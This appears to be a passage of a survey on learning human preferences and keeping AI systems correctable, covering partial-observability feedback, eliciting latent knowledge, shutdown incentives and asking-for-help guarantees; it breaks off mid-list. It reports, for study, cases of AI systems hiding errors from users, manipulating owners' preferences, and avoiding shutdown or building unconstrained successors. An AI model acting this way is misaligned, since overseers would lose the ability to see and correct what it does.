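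The result applies to a learner that assumes only that simpler explanations are more likely. Practical systems assume much more, usually that people mostly choose what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that a learner can't get them from observation alone. People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must share some normative assumptions.

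### Separating preferences from beliefs

A perfectly rational person can give a misleading answer because they are wrong about the facts. Suppose an owner tells a robot not to vacuum the guest room because they think a guest is asleep there, but the guest has left. A robot that knows the room is empty might conclude that the owner doesn't want the room clean.

Economists have long tried to infer both preferences and beliefs from people's choices. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) review this work alongside machine-learning research on the same problem, and show by counting that behaviour can't determine both. With ten states and three actions, 20 independent numbers describe a person's behaviour, but it takes 321 to describe their rewards, patience and beliefs about what each action leads to.

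Researchers therefore assume either a person's goals or their beliefs to learn the other. In a study of professional tennis players, for example, they could reasonably assume that the server wants to win the game. With some further restrictions on the form of the server's beliefs, they could then infer how the server thought the direction of a serve affected the chance of winning.

To infer preferences instead, researchers often assume that people's beliefs are correct. They also need to know how patient the person is and, in the standard method, the reward for one action in every state. They can then calculate the other rewards. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed reward is wrong, the result can still fit the observed behaviour perfectly while giving the wrong rewards and wrong predictions about what people would do in new conditions. A tennis player's goal is easy to know, but a robot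 that asks questions to discover its owner's goal can't start by assuming it.

### Feedback from people who saw only part of what happened

A person's beliefs matter most when they can't see everything the system did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. They watched on video and sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball, so their approval rewarded the wrong behaviour.

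*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare pairs of attempts and the system learns a reward function from their choices. If people see everything and their choices are noisy in a known way, unlimited comparisons reveal the value of every possible course of events, up to a constant. If people see only part of what happens, the standard method learns how good each course of events looks to them.

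In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software and can hide any error messages. The user sees only a log. Suppose, for illustration, that a successful installation is worth 2, a failure with a visible error −1, a hidden failure −5 and no attempt 0. Half of all attempts succeed. When the log is empty, the user thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it didn't try. The user therefore values an empty log at −0.5.

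| What the assistant does | How good it looks on average | What it is worth on average |
|---|---|---|
| Tries and shows any errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries and hides any errors | 0.75 | −1.5 |
| Doesn't try | −0.5 | 0 |

The assistant learns to hide errors, but it would show them if the user suspected a hidden failure more than 20% of the time. Lang and colleagues ran a small experiment based on a similar calculation, and the trained assistant changed its behaviour exactly where the theory predicted. In another example, too much suspicion causes a different problem. The user doubts that a silent log means success, so the assistant produces long, detailed logs that the user would rather not read.

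Lang and colleagues prove that a system can go wrong in only two ways in this setting, provided that what happened fully determines what people see. If the learned standard leads the system away from the best behaviour, the system either makes people overestimate it more or sacrifices real value so that they underestimate it less.

If the designers know exactly what the user believes after seeing each log, they can treat the feedback as a judgement of what the user thinks happened, which sometimes solves the problem. But a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was ready to hide errors. If the user thinks both cases are equally likely, their feedback reveals only the average value of the two. An average of 2 fits values of 2 and 2, but it also fits 10 for an assistant that was ready to hide errors and −6 for one that wasn't. A system that learned the second pair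 would have a reason to hide errors.

In general, if G is the true value of each possible course of events, the valuations that fit unlimited feedback are

G + G′ + c

Here, c is any constant, and G′ is any set of changes that averages to zero under the person's beliefs, whatever they see. G′ must also correspond to some reward function, which can rule out many changes. In the example with the detailed logs, this requirement rules out all of them, so feedback determines the true values. In the example with hidden errors, some changes remain that no number of comparisons can remove.

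Lang and colleagues tested a method that takes the user's beliefs into account on four versions of these examples. It found the best behaviour in three, while the standard method failed in all four. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors because of the remaining ambiguity. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, since the theory predicted ambiguity there too.

People don't form beliefs about every detail of what a robot did, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of broader features, such as whether the floor is clean and whether a vase is intact. If the robot's owner always believes that both are true or that neither is, their feedback reveals only the combined value of the two. The robot can learn how much the vase matters only if the owner sometimes believes that one is true without the other. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the owner's beliefs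 vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. They acknowledge that nobody has a complete list of the features people care about. They suggest adapting a large AI model so that its internal features can express whatever the person's features express, but they have not tested this.

### The diamond and the camera

Training a system to answer truthfully when asked what happened runs into the same ambiguity, for reasons Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge*.

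"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imagined AI system that protects a diamond by controlling a building full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, works out what a camera would show after each possible sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out a sequence whose video looks good to them. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one might let a thief replace the diamond with a perfect fake while the video still looks good. But to predict that video, the predictor must have taken the swap into account.

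The designers therefore add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple cases, where people can be sure of the right answer. At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly:

- A direct translator finds out where the diamond is according to the predictor, and says so in human terms.
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and says that.

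The translator and the simulator both say "yes" if the diamond sits untouched and "no" if a thief carries it off in full view. They disagree only about the perfect fake, where the translator says "no" and the simulator says "yes". Training can't include that case, because the people who supply the answers would also get it wrong. Asking more questions about cases that people judge correctly would never separate the two reporters. If people occasionally make mistakes, the simulator does better in training because it copies their mistakes.

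Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to collect better answers. In one, a person operates the building, tries to fool the others and then reveals what happened. If people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera and the operator exploits the ninth, an ordinary observer might check three others and notice nothing. A reporter that imitated this observer would give a wrong answer, but one that imitated an extremely thorough observer, who checks all 100, would answer correctly. The reporter imitating the thorough observer would still fail if the system exploited a weakness that no human knows about.

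AI assistants could first teach people as much as possible about the building. The rival would then be a reporter that imitates the best-informed human. This reporter would be wrong less often, but the predictor might still use information that the assistants couldn't explain with reasonable effort. People could instead adopt whatever model of the world makes the best predictions. But that model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", and then they couldn't use it to answer the question.

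Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can imagine any plausible case in which it fails, however unlikely. Their argument therefore shows that training could produce a human simulator, but gives little evidence of how often it would. They think a direct translator might well be the more natural result, since the predictor already represents what is happening.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the argument as two theorems. They call an answer honest if it reports what the system itself considers most likely. In the first theorem, evaluators make mistakes during training in a pattern the system can learn, and every system that does as well as possible under their feedback simulates them. In the second, evaluators make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and a training method that is indifferent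 between equally capable systems may produce a simulator.

Suppose a system learns to judge whether computer code is correct from programs that engineers have labeled without error. The goals "say whether the code works" and "say what an engineer would think" fit those labels equally well. The two goals require different answers when a program contains a bug too subtle for the engineers to find.

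The second theorem is worded with "may" because it covers only methods that don't favour one capable system over another. Real training methods do favour some systems, and could favour honest ones. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its users divide the world into the same variables, so they don't consider a system that has no concept of a diamond. They offer no solution, but suggest giving feedback on what happens inside the system as well as on its answers.

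### When asking changes the answer

People often form a preference only when asked, and how the question is asked can affect what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which the order of the questions changed people's assessments of their own values. Two robots could therefore ask the same owner the same questions in different orders and learn different goals, even if both recorded the answers accurately.

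A learner may also benefit from steering the answer. Suppose a robot is scored on how well it satisfies the wish its owner finally expresses. It can arrange a beach holiday worth 10 to an owner who wants one, or a hiking trip worth 4 to an owner who wants that, and the owner hasn't decided. A neutral question gets each answer half the time, so the robot can expect to score 7. A leading question always gets "beach", so the robot scores 3 points more by asking it. A robot that chose questions purely for information would never ask the leading question, because it would already know the answer.

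In 2020, Stuart Armstrong and colleagues studied learners that can rig the learning process in this way, and showed that rigging is impossible if the learner treats answers as evidence about a fact that its own actions can't change. This works if the owner already has a favourite kind of holiday, but if the owner is undecided, there may be no such fact.

Carroll and colleagues studied the wider problem in 2024 with a model in which a system's actions can change what people want. They compared eight definitions of what the system should aim for, and each either allowed influence that people wouldn't want or made the system too cautious.

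A system could also change people deliberately while remaining unsure what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a robot that can give its owner new desires that are very easy to satisfy. The robot assigns only a 1% chance to the new desires being what matters. Suppose leaving the owner alone is worth 50 points, while changing them is worth 1,000 if the new desires are what matters and 45 if the old ones are. Changing the owner is then worth 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 45 = 54.55 points on average, which is more than 50, so the robot does it.

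Afterwards, the owner's behaviour could mean either that they are rationally pursuing what they now want or that the robot has overridden their real preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding as putting someone in a situation where they act badly by their own reward function, but a learner can apply this definition only if it knows that reward function. The definition also counts failing to make someone perfectly rational as overriding them, so a robot that followed it might take control away from any owner who makes mistakes.

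### Assumptions about human error

One reply is that designers can safely assume people are right about some questions. If the robot asks whether it should let a pan catch fire, a contrary owner says "yes" and a sensible one says "no". A single "no" therefore rules out a contrary owner, provided that people reason the same way about everything. Otherwise, the owner could still be sensible about fires and contrary about food.

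The designers also have to decide which questions people answer reliably, and these will mostly be easy ones. In the diamond example, people answered every training question correctly, but this didn't determine the reporter's answer about the fake. Designers who assume that people answer easy questions reliably therefore need a second assumption that connects the easy questions to the hard ones.

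A second reply is to describe how people go wrong. The most common description treats mistakes as random, with worse mistakes being rarer. This fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose an owner prefers fruit but gives in to temptation and asks for cake on eight evenings out of ten. The owner's robot assumes that people pick their preferred food 90% of the time and that their mistakes are independent. It concludes that the odds are 9⁶, or 531,441 to 1, that the owner prefers cake, and more evenings like these would raise the odds further.

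More realistic models of human behaviour can allow for temptation, impatience or limited planning, but the conclusions still depend on which model the designers choose. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer trying to infer the preferences of a person who is still learning how to act. If the observer assumes only that the person's average shortfall eventually disappears, it can identify the person's favourite action in each state but, in general, nothing else about their preferences. If it assumes instead that the probability of an action falls in a specific way as the action gets worse, it can estimate the whole reward function, though its accuracy depends on how often the person visits each state.

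Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in describing what people believe cause only small errors in the learned values, if a correct description would have left no ambiguity. But more feedback doesn't correct such errors. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) derive a similar limit in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, for a case where the learner, rather than the person, sees only part of the situation. One part of the error shrinks as people make more comparisons, but another comes from the learner's imperfect model of the world and stays the same until someone improves the model.

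Designers might also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who stays in a hand against Bob. She may want to win money and think, from her cards, that she is ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that he is ahead. Her action is the same in both cases. If she were a computer program, a reader could tell from her code whether she was calculating from the cards or from Bob's manner. The reader would still have to know that a variable named "cards" really stood for cards, and a human brain doesn't have even those labels.

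### Helping people see more

Many of the errors above would disappear if people could see what happened. Designers can add cameras, or pay for a few thorough investigations alongside many quick judgements. Christiano and colleagues think extra sensors are sensible but don't want to rely on them. A system that searches for plans whose results look good may find one that fools all the sensors, and the designers would then be adding sensors to guard against the system they built to protect the diamond.

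*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) suggests training a language model under several levels of oversight and telling it how good each one is, then asking it in use to behave as if an ideal evaluator were watching. The hope is that the model already knows much of what such an evaluator would notice, and that seeing several levels of oversight will teach it the direction of improvement.

Suppose a model is trained on answers from a hurried evaluator, a careful one, and a careful one with expert help. The model still has to extrapolate to an evaluator better than all three. It could learn that better evaluators get closer to the truth, or that they run more of the checks people know how to do. Both lessons fit all three evaluators, but they give different answers about a fake diamond that no human check can detect.

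## The case that a learner can act safely without eliminating every rival

Suppose a household robot has two candidate rules left, "vacuum unless someone is asleep" and "vacuum unless a guest is in the house". Under both rules, the robot vacuums if the house is empty and waits if a guest is asleep. It needs to ask only when the rules conflict, for example when a guest is in the house and everyone is awake.

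On the fourth view, a learner should treat all its ambiguity this way, acting where the remaining candidates agree and asking where they differ. It never has to eliminate rivals that differ only in situations that never arise.

### Learners that can answer "I don't know"

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) turned this idea into a formal standard. Situations arrive one at a time, in whatever order is worst for the learner. In each one, the learner either gives an answer or says "I don't know", in which case it observes the right answer. Every answer it gives must be within a permitted error, and the chance of any failure over the whole run must stay below a preset level. The number of times it says "I don't know" must also stay within a fixed limit.

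The simplest algorithm of this kind keeps every candidate consistent with the answers so far. If all the remaining candidates give the same answer, the learner outputs it. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know" and receives the right answer, which eliminates at least one candidate because at least two disagreed. A learner that starts with N candidates therefore outputs "I don't know" at most N − 1 times.

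In one of their examples, the learner predicts whether a fight will break out in a bar. One regular, the troublemaker, starts a fight whenever they are there, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. With 20 regulars there are 380 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the learner says "I don't know" at most 379 times, although 20 people can form over a million different groups. The learner may never work out who the troublemaker is, but if that person stops coming, the ambiguity does no harm.

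The method can also work with infinitely many candidates. Suppose the cost of a road is a weighted sum of three known features, and the learner doesn't know the weights. It has seen that a road with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1. Infinitely many sets of weights fit these observations, but all of them give a road with features (0, 1, 1) a cost of 2. They give different costs for a road with features (0, 0, 1), so the learner has to report that it doesn't know that road's cost.

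A robot gains much less when it has a million rival hypotheses, each with an exception for a single situation. In every new situation one rival disagrees with all the others, so the robot has to ask each time. It avoids only the questions about situations that never come up. A robot that always followed the majority would make at most one mistake, because that mistake would reveal the exception.

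The same gap between asking and guessing can appear with more ordinary rules. Li and colleagues consider rules that give "yes" only when every condition on an unknown list holds. With 40 possible conditions, a learner that guesses when it is unsure makes at most 41 mistakes. One that must never be wrong may have to say "I don't know" on the order of a million times. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) studies learners between these extremes, which may make some mistakes and sometimes say "I don't know". If mistakes do little harm, designers can tolerate more of them to reduce the number of questions.

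### A limit on serious mistakes

Amin and colleagues designed a learner for tasks chosen by the environment. It never queries the person, and gets a demonstration only after a serious mistake. Suppose the person's private reward function consists of d unknown numbers, each between −1 and 1. The possible reward functions then fill a d-dimensional cube. The learner encloses this cube in the smallest ellipsoid (a stretched or squashed sphere) that contains it, and acts as if the reward function at the ellipsoid's centre were the true one.

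Let θ be the person's true private reward function, c the centre of the ellipsoid and R the known reward for the task. Let x describe how much time the learner's proposed behaviour spends in each state, and x* how much the person's demonstration spends there. A mistake is serious if the demonstration is better by more than some tolerance ε:

(θ + R) · (x* − x) > ε

But the learner chose its behaviour because nothing was better according to the centre:

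(c + R) · (x* − x) ≤ 0

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the task reward:

(θ − c) · (x* − x) > ε

The true reward function must therefore lie on a known side of a flat boundary through the centre. The learner discards everything on the other side and encloses the remaining half in a new ellipsoid, again the smallest possible.

The new ellipsoid is more than half the size of the old one, because it has to enclose the entire remaining half and so includes some of the discarded region. But its volume is at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times the old volume. With ten unknown numbers (d = 10), each serious mistake shrinks the ellipsoid's volume by at least 4.4%.

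This can't go on forever, because reward functions very close to the true one always survive. If a candidate differs from the truth by no more than ε/2 in every number, it can't reverse a comparison that the demonstration won by more than ε. The ellipsoid starts as a ball of radius √d and always contains a ball of radius ε/4. Dividing the logarithm of the ratio of these volumes by the least reduction per mistake gives the mistake bound:

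2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε)

The formula uses the natural logarithm. For ten unknown numbers and a tolerance of 0.1, it gives 220 × 4.84, so the learner makes at most 1,064 serious mistakes, however many tasks it faces. Cutting the tolerance to 0.01 raises the limit only to 1,571, but a hundred unknown numbers at the original tolerance raise it to about 121,000.

Some mistakes are unavoidable. Amin and colleagues construct tasks that each depend on whether one unknown number exceeds a threshold, with the threshold placed so that both answers are equally likely. Every learner is then wrong about half the time, and each answer halves the range for that number. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to d log(1/ε). With ten unknown numbers (d = 10) and a tolerance of 0.1 (ε = 0.1), a learner makes roughly 17 mistakes on these tasks. That is far fewer than 1,064,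 so a better algorithm may exist.

The bound doesn't address identification. Amin and colleagues prove that if no possible task could make the learner err again, its estimate of every number is within ε of the truth. So a learner whose estimate is further off than that could still make a serious mistake in some possible task. It can't seek out that task because the environment chooses the tasks, and that one could come at any time or not at all.

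The person therefore has to keep checking indefinitely. They can prevent the damage by checking each plan before the robot acts on it. If they watch the robot act instead, they see mistakes only as they happen. Amin and colleagues also analyse this second arrangement, where the person takes over at the point of the error and shows one good way to continue. Because single runs are noisy, the learner has to combine a batch of them before each cut, and the mistake bound grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε².

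They say that a poor plan arguably shouldn't count as a mistake if the person doesn't notice it was poor. That is reasonable for matters of taste, but it would excuse a robot that let a thief replace a diamond with a perfect fake.

### When one mistake is too many

A thousand serious mistakes in a lifetime might be acceptable for a robot that tidies rooms, but not for one that performs surgery. Software agents can make serious mistakes too. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) lists deleted records, sent messages and committed payments among the actions an AI agent may be unable to undo, and points out that one such action early on can limit every later correction.

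Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor for help. In each round, the agent observes a situation and either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do, and the agent then does the same. The payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, where a catastrophe is any irreparable harm. The agent never observes this payoff and learns only from the mentor.

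The standard is very strict because the payoffs multiply across rounds. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand rounds. Plaut and colleagues require that, as the number of rounds grows, the agent's total chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's and the share of rounds in which it asks falls to zero. Reducing the average risk per round isn't enough to meet this standard.

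Asking for help doesn't achieve this by itself, because the agent must know when to ask. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. If x and x′ are two situations, m(x) is the mentor's action in x, and μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after taking action a in x, then

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

Reusing the mentor's action in a different situation changes the risk by at most L times the distance between the two situations. If the mentor has shown what to do about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, the same action is probably about as safe for a 3.1 mm spot.

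Even this assumption isn't enough in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that without further restrictions, any agent that asks in a vanishing share of rounds is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor never would. The proof divides the range of situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action, and the agent learns nothing about one section by asking about another. Each section therefore needs its own question, as with the million vacuuming rivals. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 questions, and L is 1. The agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times. Each wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe every time is about 1 in 77,000.

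The mentor's policy must also belong to a known set of policies that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The algorithm uses an ordinary learning method to predict what the mentor would do, and improves its predictions by occasionally asking the mentor at random times. This limits how often the agent is wrong. Before acting on a prediction, the agent looks for a similar earlier situation in which it asked and the mentor took that same action. If it finds none, it asks the mentor. This check limits how dangerous each error can be.

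The agent needs to ask less often over time because asking about one unfamiliar situation can make nearby situations familiar too. If the mentor confirms the agent's prediction, the agent won't have to ask about that action again in any nearby situation, and a limited space contains only so many such neighbourhoods. If the mentor contradicts the prediction, the agent may still have to ask about that action nearby, but the learning method ensures that contradictions are also rare.

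*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, a 2025 follow-up by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, extends the result from safety to usefulness. It compares an agent's reward with that of a mentor who starts in the same place but follows their own path. By this measure, an agent that gets trapped on the first day falls further behind the mentor for as long as it runs. Many earlier standards would not have penalized the agent for getting trapped, because they compared its performance only with the best it could do from inside the trap. The new agent's average reward approaches or exceeds the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help again shrinks toward zero.

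The share of rounds in which the agent asks a question can vanish very slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the number of questions grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of rounds. Leaving constant factors aside, with one number and a million rounds, the agent asks about 3% of the time. With ten numbers it asks more than half the time, and it would need 10⁴⁴ rounds to reach 1%. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use and suggest that starting with a set of existing examples could reduce the number of questions considerably.

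Their agent needs a measure of distance that reflects what matters, but it doesn't need a list of possible goals. If the danger of a spot jumps at exactly 3 mm, a good measure has to place 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart, and it also has to place a mirror-imaged dog far from an ordinary one. The agent only has to compute how far it is from the nearest familiar situation, not explain why. But the guarantee requires a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and whether trained networks have anything close to one is an empirical question.

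### Agents that expect the worst

An agent can also recognise danger from its own uncertainty about the world. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that assigns a probability to each of many models of how the world works. It keeps only the most probable models, enough to cover, say, 95% of its belief. It then scores each plan by its expected reward under whichever of those models is worst for that plan, and chooses the plan with the highest score. This favours familiar plans, which do well under all of the models, over untried ones, which probably do badly under at least one.

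Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor. At each step it draws one of its models of the world at random, according to their probabilities, along with a model of the mentor. If the mentor would do sufficiently better in that world than the agent would in its own worst case, the agent hands the decision to the mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the chance of handing over falls to zero. They also prove that, for any event in a chosen class, designers can make the agent pessimistic enough that the event very probably never happens unless the mentor causes it first. The designers don't have to describe the event to the agent.

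*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) reaches stronger guarantees with a simpler design. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. Once it has had good rewards for a long time, it has little to gain and much to lose by changing its behavior. If it assigns probability p to receiving −L forever, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. A mentor takes over whenever the expected value falls to −1 or below, so if L is 999, a 0.2% chance of receiving −L forever is enough to bring in the mentor.

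New events trigger this handover because the agent considers every environment that a computer program could describe. Some of these environments turn disastrous the first time a particular event happens, and no amount of earlier experience can rule them out. The agent gives these environments more probability when a shorter program can recognise the event. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough for the length of that program, the agent is never the first to trigger the event when acting for itself. Each extra bit of length doubles the L required.

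This protection covers many rival goals at once. Two goals that have always agreed may disagree when something unprecedented happens, and at that point a mentor is in charge. The agent also hands control to its mentors at random to learn from them, but less and less often. The chance of starting a stretch of mentor control this way is 1 in 10 at step 1,000 and 1 in 100 at step 1,000,000.

The drawback is that the agent can't distinguish good surprises from bad ones. If none of its mentors could cure a disease, the agent may avoid curing it because the patient's recovery would be a new kind of event. The agent is also impossible to compute exactly, so for now the theorems apply only to an ideal that a practical system might approximate. And they guarantee only that the agent won't be the first to cause a catastrophe, which helps little if a mentor might cause one.

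### When the intended goal is not on the list

All these guarantees assume that the learner starts with the truth among its possibilities. The truth is the right rule for Li and colleagues, the true reward function for Amin and colleagues, the mentor's policy for Plaut and colleagues, and the true environment for Cohen and colleagues. Li and colleagues state that if the assumption fails, the limit on how often the learner says "I don't know" still holds but its answers need not be accurate, so it can stop asking while it is still wrong.

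The robot at the start of this section could easily fail this way. Suppose the owner's real rule is "vacuum unless someone is asleep or on the phone". When a guest visits and everyone is awake and off the phone, the robot asks, and the owner tells it to vacuum. That eliminates the rule about guests and leaves one candidate, which the robot now treats as certain. Because the robot asks only when candidates disagree, it never asks again, and it vacuums while someone is on the phone.

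An objection from the owner would show that the list was incomplete, but a robot that allows for human error can dismiss it as a mistake. Suppose the robot thinks its owner wrongly tells it to stop in 1% of cases where it should carry on, that such errors are independent, and that the odds are 10,000 to 1 against any goal that would justify stopping. One command to stop reduces the odds to 100 to 1, a second makes them even, and a third makes them 100 to 1 in favour of such a goal. If the goal that justifies stopping isn't on the list, its probability is zero, and no number of commands will raise it.

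This matters because some researchers hoped that uncertainty about the goal would itself make AI systems accept correction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) summarises the idea that, if a system is suitably uncertain about its reward function, a person's attempt to switch it off is evidence that being switched off serves its goal. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives scenarios in assistance games where errors in the programmed reward function remove the system's incentive to obey. The system obeys because the command is evidence about which actions are valuable, and a programmer's mistake can leave it with nothing to learn from the command. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate about whether uncertainty that depends on such details is desirable or a flaw.

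A related objection comes from MIRI, the research organisation associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it in plain language as a reply to CHAI, Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. According to the objection, a system that defers to people because they know more about the goal would do even better to learn what they know and then stop deferring.

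Suppose a system considers three goals equally likely. Pursuing any one of them would earn 100 points on that goal and none on the others. If people switched the system off, they would earn 60 points on the right goal. Acting on a guess would earn about 33 points on average, so being switched off looks better. But if the system can first learn the right goal by watching people, it can expect 100. It therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off before it finishes learning, and no reason to accept being switched off afterwards.

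If the right goal is one of the three, this does little harm, since the system ends up pursuing what people want and doing it better than they could. The danger is a list that contains only wrong goals. The 2022 account gives the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It would have reason to ask people about colours, but once it had its answer, it would treat their objections to paperclips as irrelevant.

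Designers can't easily fix this by keeping the system uncertain. If the system believes that human behaviour reveals nothing more about the goal, it will learn nothing from an attempt to switch it off. If some uncertainty remains after it has learned all it can, it will act on a weighted average of the remaining goals, much as if it had a single fixed goal.

A longer list of candidate goals is less likely to omit the intended one, but it gives the learner more to ask about, and *ARCHES* notes that a system with too much uncertainty about its reward can underperform. Designers could also reserve some probability for "none of these". Repeated objections could then raise that probability, as in the example with odds of 10,000 to 1. But the system can't calculate the best action for a goal it can't describe, so designers would have to tell it separately to stop or hand over control in that case.

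Carey concludes that obedience to a shutdown command should rest on weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified part of the system works, instead of on the whole list of goals and probabilities. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) supports the worry with a no-go result for agents that only maximise expected reward. In its setting, being switched off brings zero reward forever, while states that people consider catastrophic still bring positive reward, so such an agent would rather continue in a catastrophe than be switched off.

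The golden handcuffs are one attempt at a separate safeguard. The agent's own low expectations trigger a handover to a mentor, so the handover doesn't depend on a person noticing the problem or on the agent accepting their judgement. The agent plans as if it would never hand over, so it has no direct reason to prevent a handover. Ebtekar and Cohen expect this to be more robust than an off switch the agent has learned to ignore in its planning, since such an agent might discover that people can still switch it off and try to protect itself. The safeguard still has a gap, because the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then took over the original agent might be unable to stop the new one.

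## Whether a learner can tell which questions to ask

A robot that asks only when its candidate goals disagree will never ask about a goal it has not considered. The guarantees for asking a mentor avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can always recognise an unfamiliar situation. A real learner has to notice for itself that the evidence leaves something unresolved, and then find the question that would resolve it. If it can't, having a person available to answer questions helps little.

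### The tank classifier

According to an old story in machine learning, an army trained a neural network to spot tanks among trees. The network did very well on photographs held back from training but failed on new ones. All the photographs with tanks came from one day and all those without from another. One day was sunny and the other cloudy, so the network had learned only to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

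The story may be a fable, and its versions disagree about which day was sunny. But Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, report a similar case from the laboratory of the computer scientist Tom Dietterich. A classifier learned to identify several kinds of bug on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy. The laboratory had made the slides for each kind on different days, and the classifier was telling the kinds apart by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

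Taylor and colleagues, who worked at MIRI, call the underlying problem inductive ambiguity identification. A system should notice when its training data leaves the right answer badly underdetermined, and ask a person only then. In their version of the story, the network has to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. An ideal learner would notice that it had never seen a Soviet tank on a cloudy day and ask about one.

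Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, a page from an online reference work on AI alignment, explains how active learning could fail to ask the right questions. Brightness is a very simple rule, so the network probably learns it first. An ordinary active learner then looks for the exact boundary between its two classes by showing the user pictures of middling brightness, which could be meaningless fields of random pixels. The user sees no tank in any of them and keeps answering "not a tank", and the learner concludes that only very bright pictures count. Each correct answer eliminates some candidate rules, but all the candidates are about brightness, so the learner never asks a question that would distinguish bright pictures from pictures of tanks.

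A person who looked at the same photographs might ask, "Do you mean tanks or sunny days?" To ask that, the person must see that the labels could express two different ideas, which is a different task from finding the exact boundary of one idea.

A learner could also fail by asking about too much. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines a system that learns what to value from real cases of happy people, rated highly, and suffering people, rated poorly. The data includes no mechanical dolls that act happy, so the system may rate such dolls highly and build them. A safe learner would have to find the features its data gives no information about and ask about those, but there are countless such features. Soares describes a learner that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about elevation, and asks whether people need brains only long after the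 programmers have lost interest.

The learner therefore needs to represent the feature that matters and have some idea of which features people are likely to care about. Taylor and colleagues explain that a classifier that tracks its own uncertainty would become unsure about the right pictures if it had a variable for how much brightness matters. Choosing the right variables is the hard part. They add that ordinary neural networks don't identify ambiguities by default, because these networks tend to be far too confident.

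Soares suggests that an advanced system with a good model of people might already have the information it needs to rank brains above breezes, and that the difficulty would be getting it to use that information correctly. One commenter on the Arbital page similarly argues that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what people would say about an unusual case, so the problem is more one of motivation than ability. A reply points out that if the system is still learning what a "user" is and what users want, designers can't assume it has already solved that problem whenever it faces a simpler one.

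Arbital also suggests that a program could generate random examples of the rule it has learned, and a second program could try to distinguish them from the real training pictures. If the first program had learned only to detect brightness, its examples would be bright images without tanks, and the difference would show that the rule leaves something out. Alternatively, designers could block the rule the network has learned and train it again to see whether it finds another. Lee, Yao and Finn later put a similar idea into practice using networks with several output heads.

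### Agents that asked too late

Trinh and colleagues tested whether CoinRun agents would ask for help in time. They trained one agent in the usual way, with the coin always at the far right, and a second agent, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. At each step, the rule being tested decided whether the agent should act alone or ask the expert and take the action it recommended. The agent scored 10 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise. How much a person's time is worth varies between applications, so the researchers didn't deduct points for asking. Instead, they compared the rules when each asked for help on the same share of steps.

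Five of the rules used the agent's uncertainty about its next move. The agent's network gives each action a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities, from which it draws an action. The rules made the agent ask when:

- the highest probability was low
- the highest raw score was low
- the probability of the action it had drawn was low
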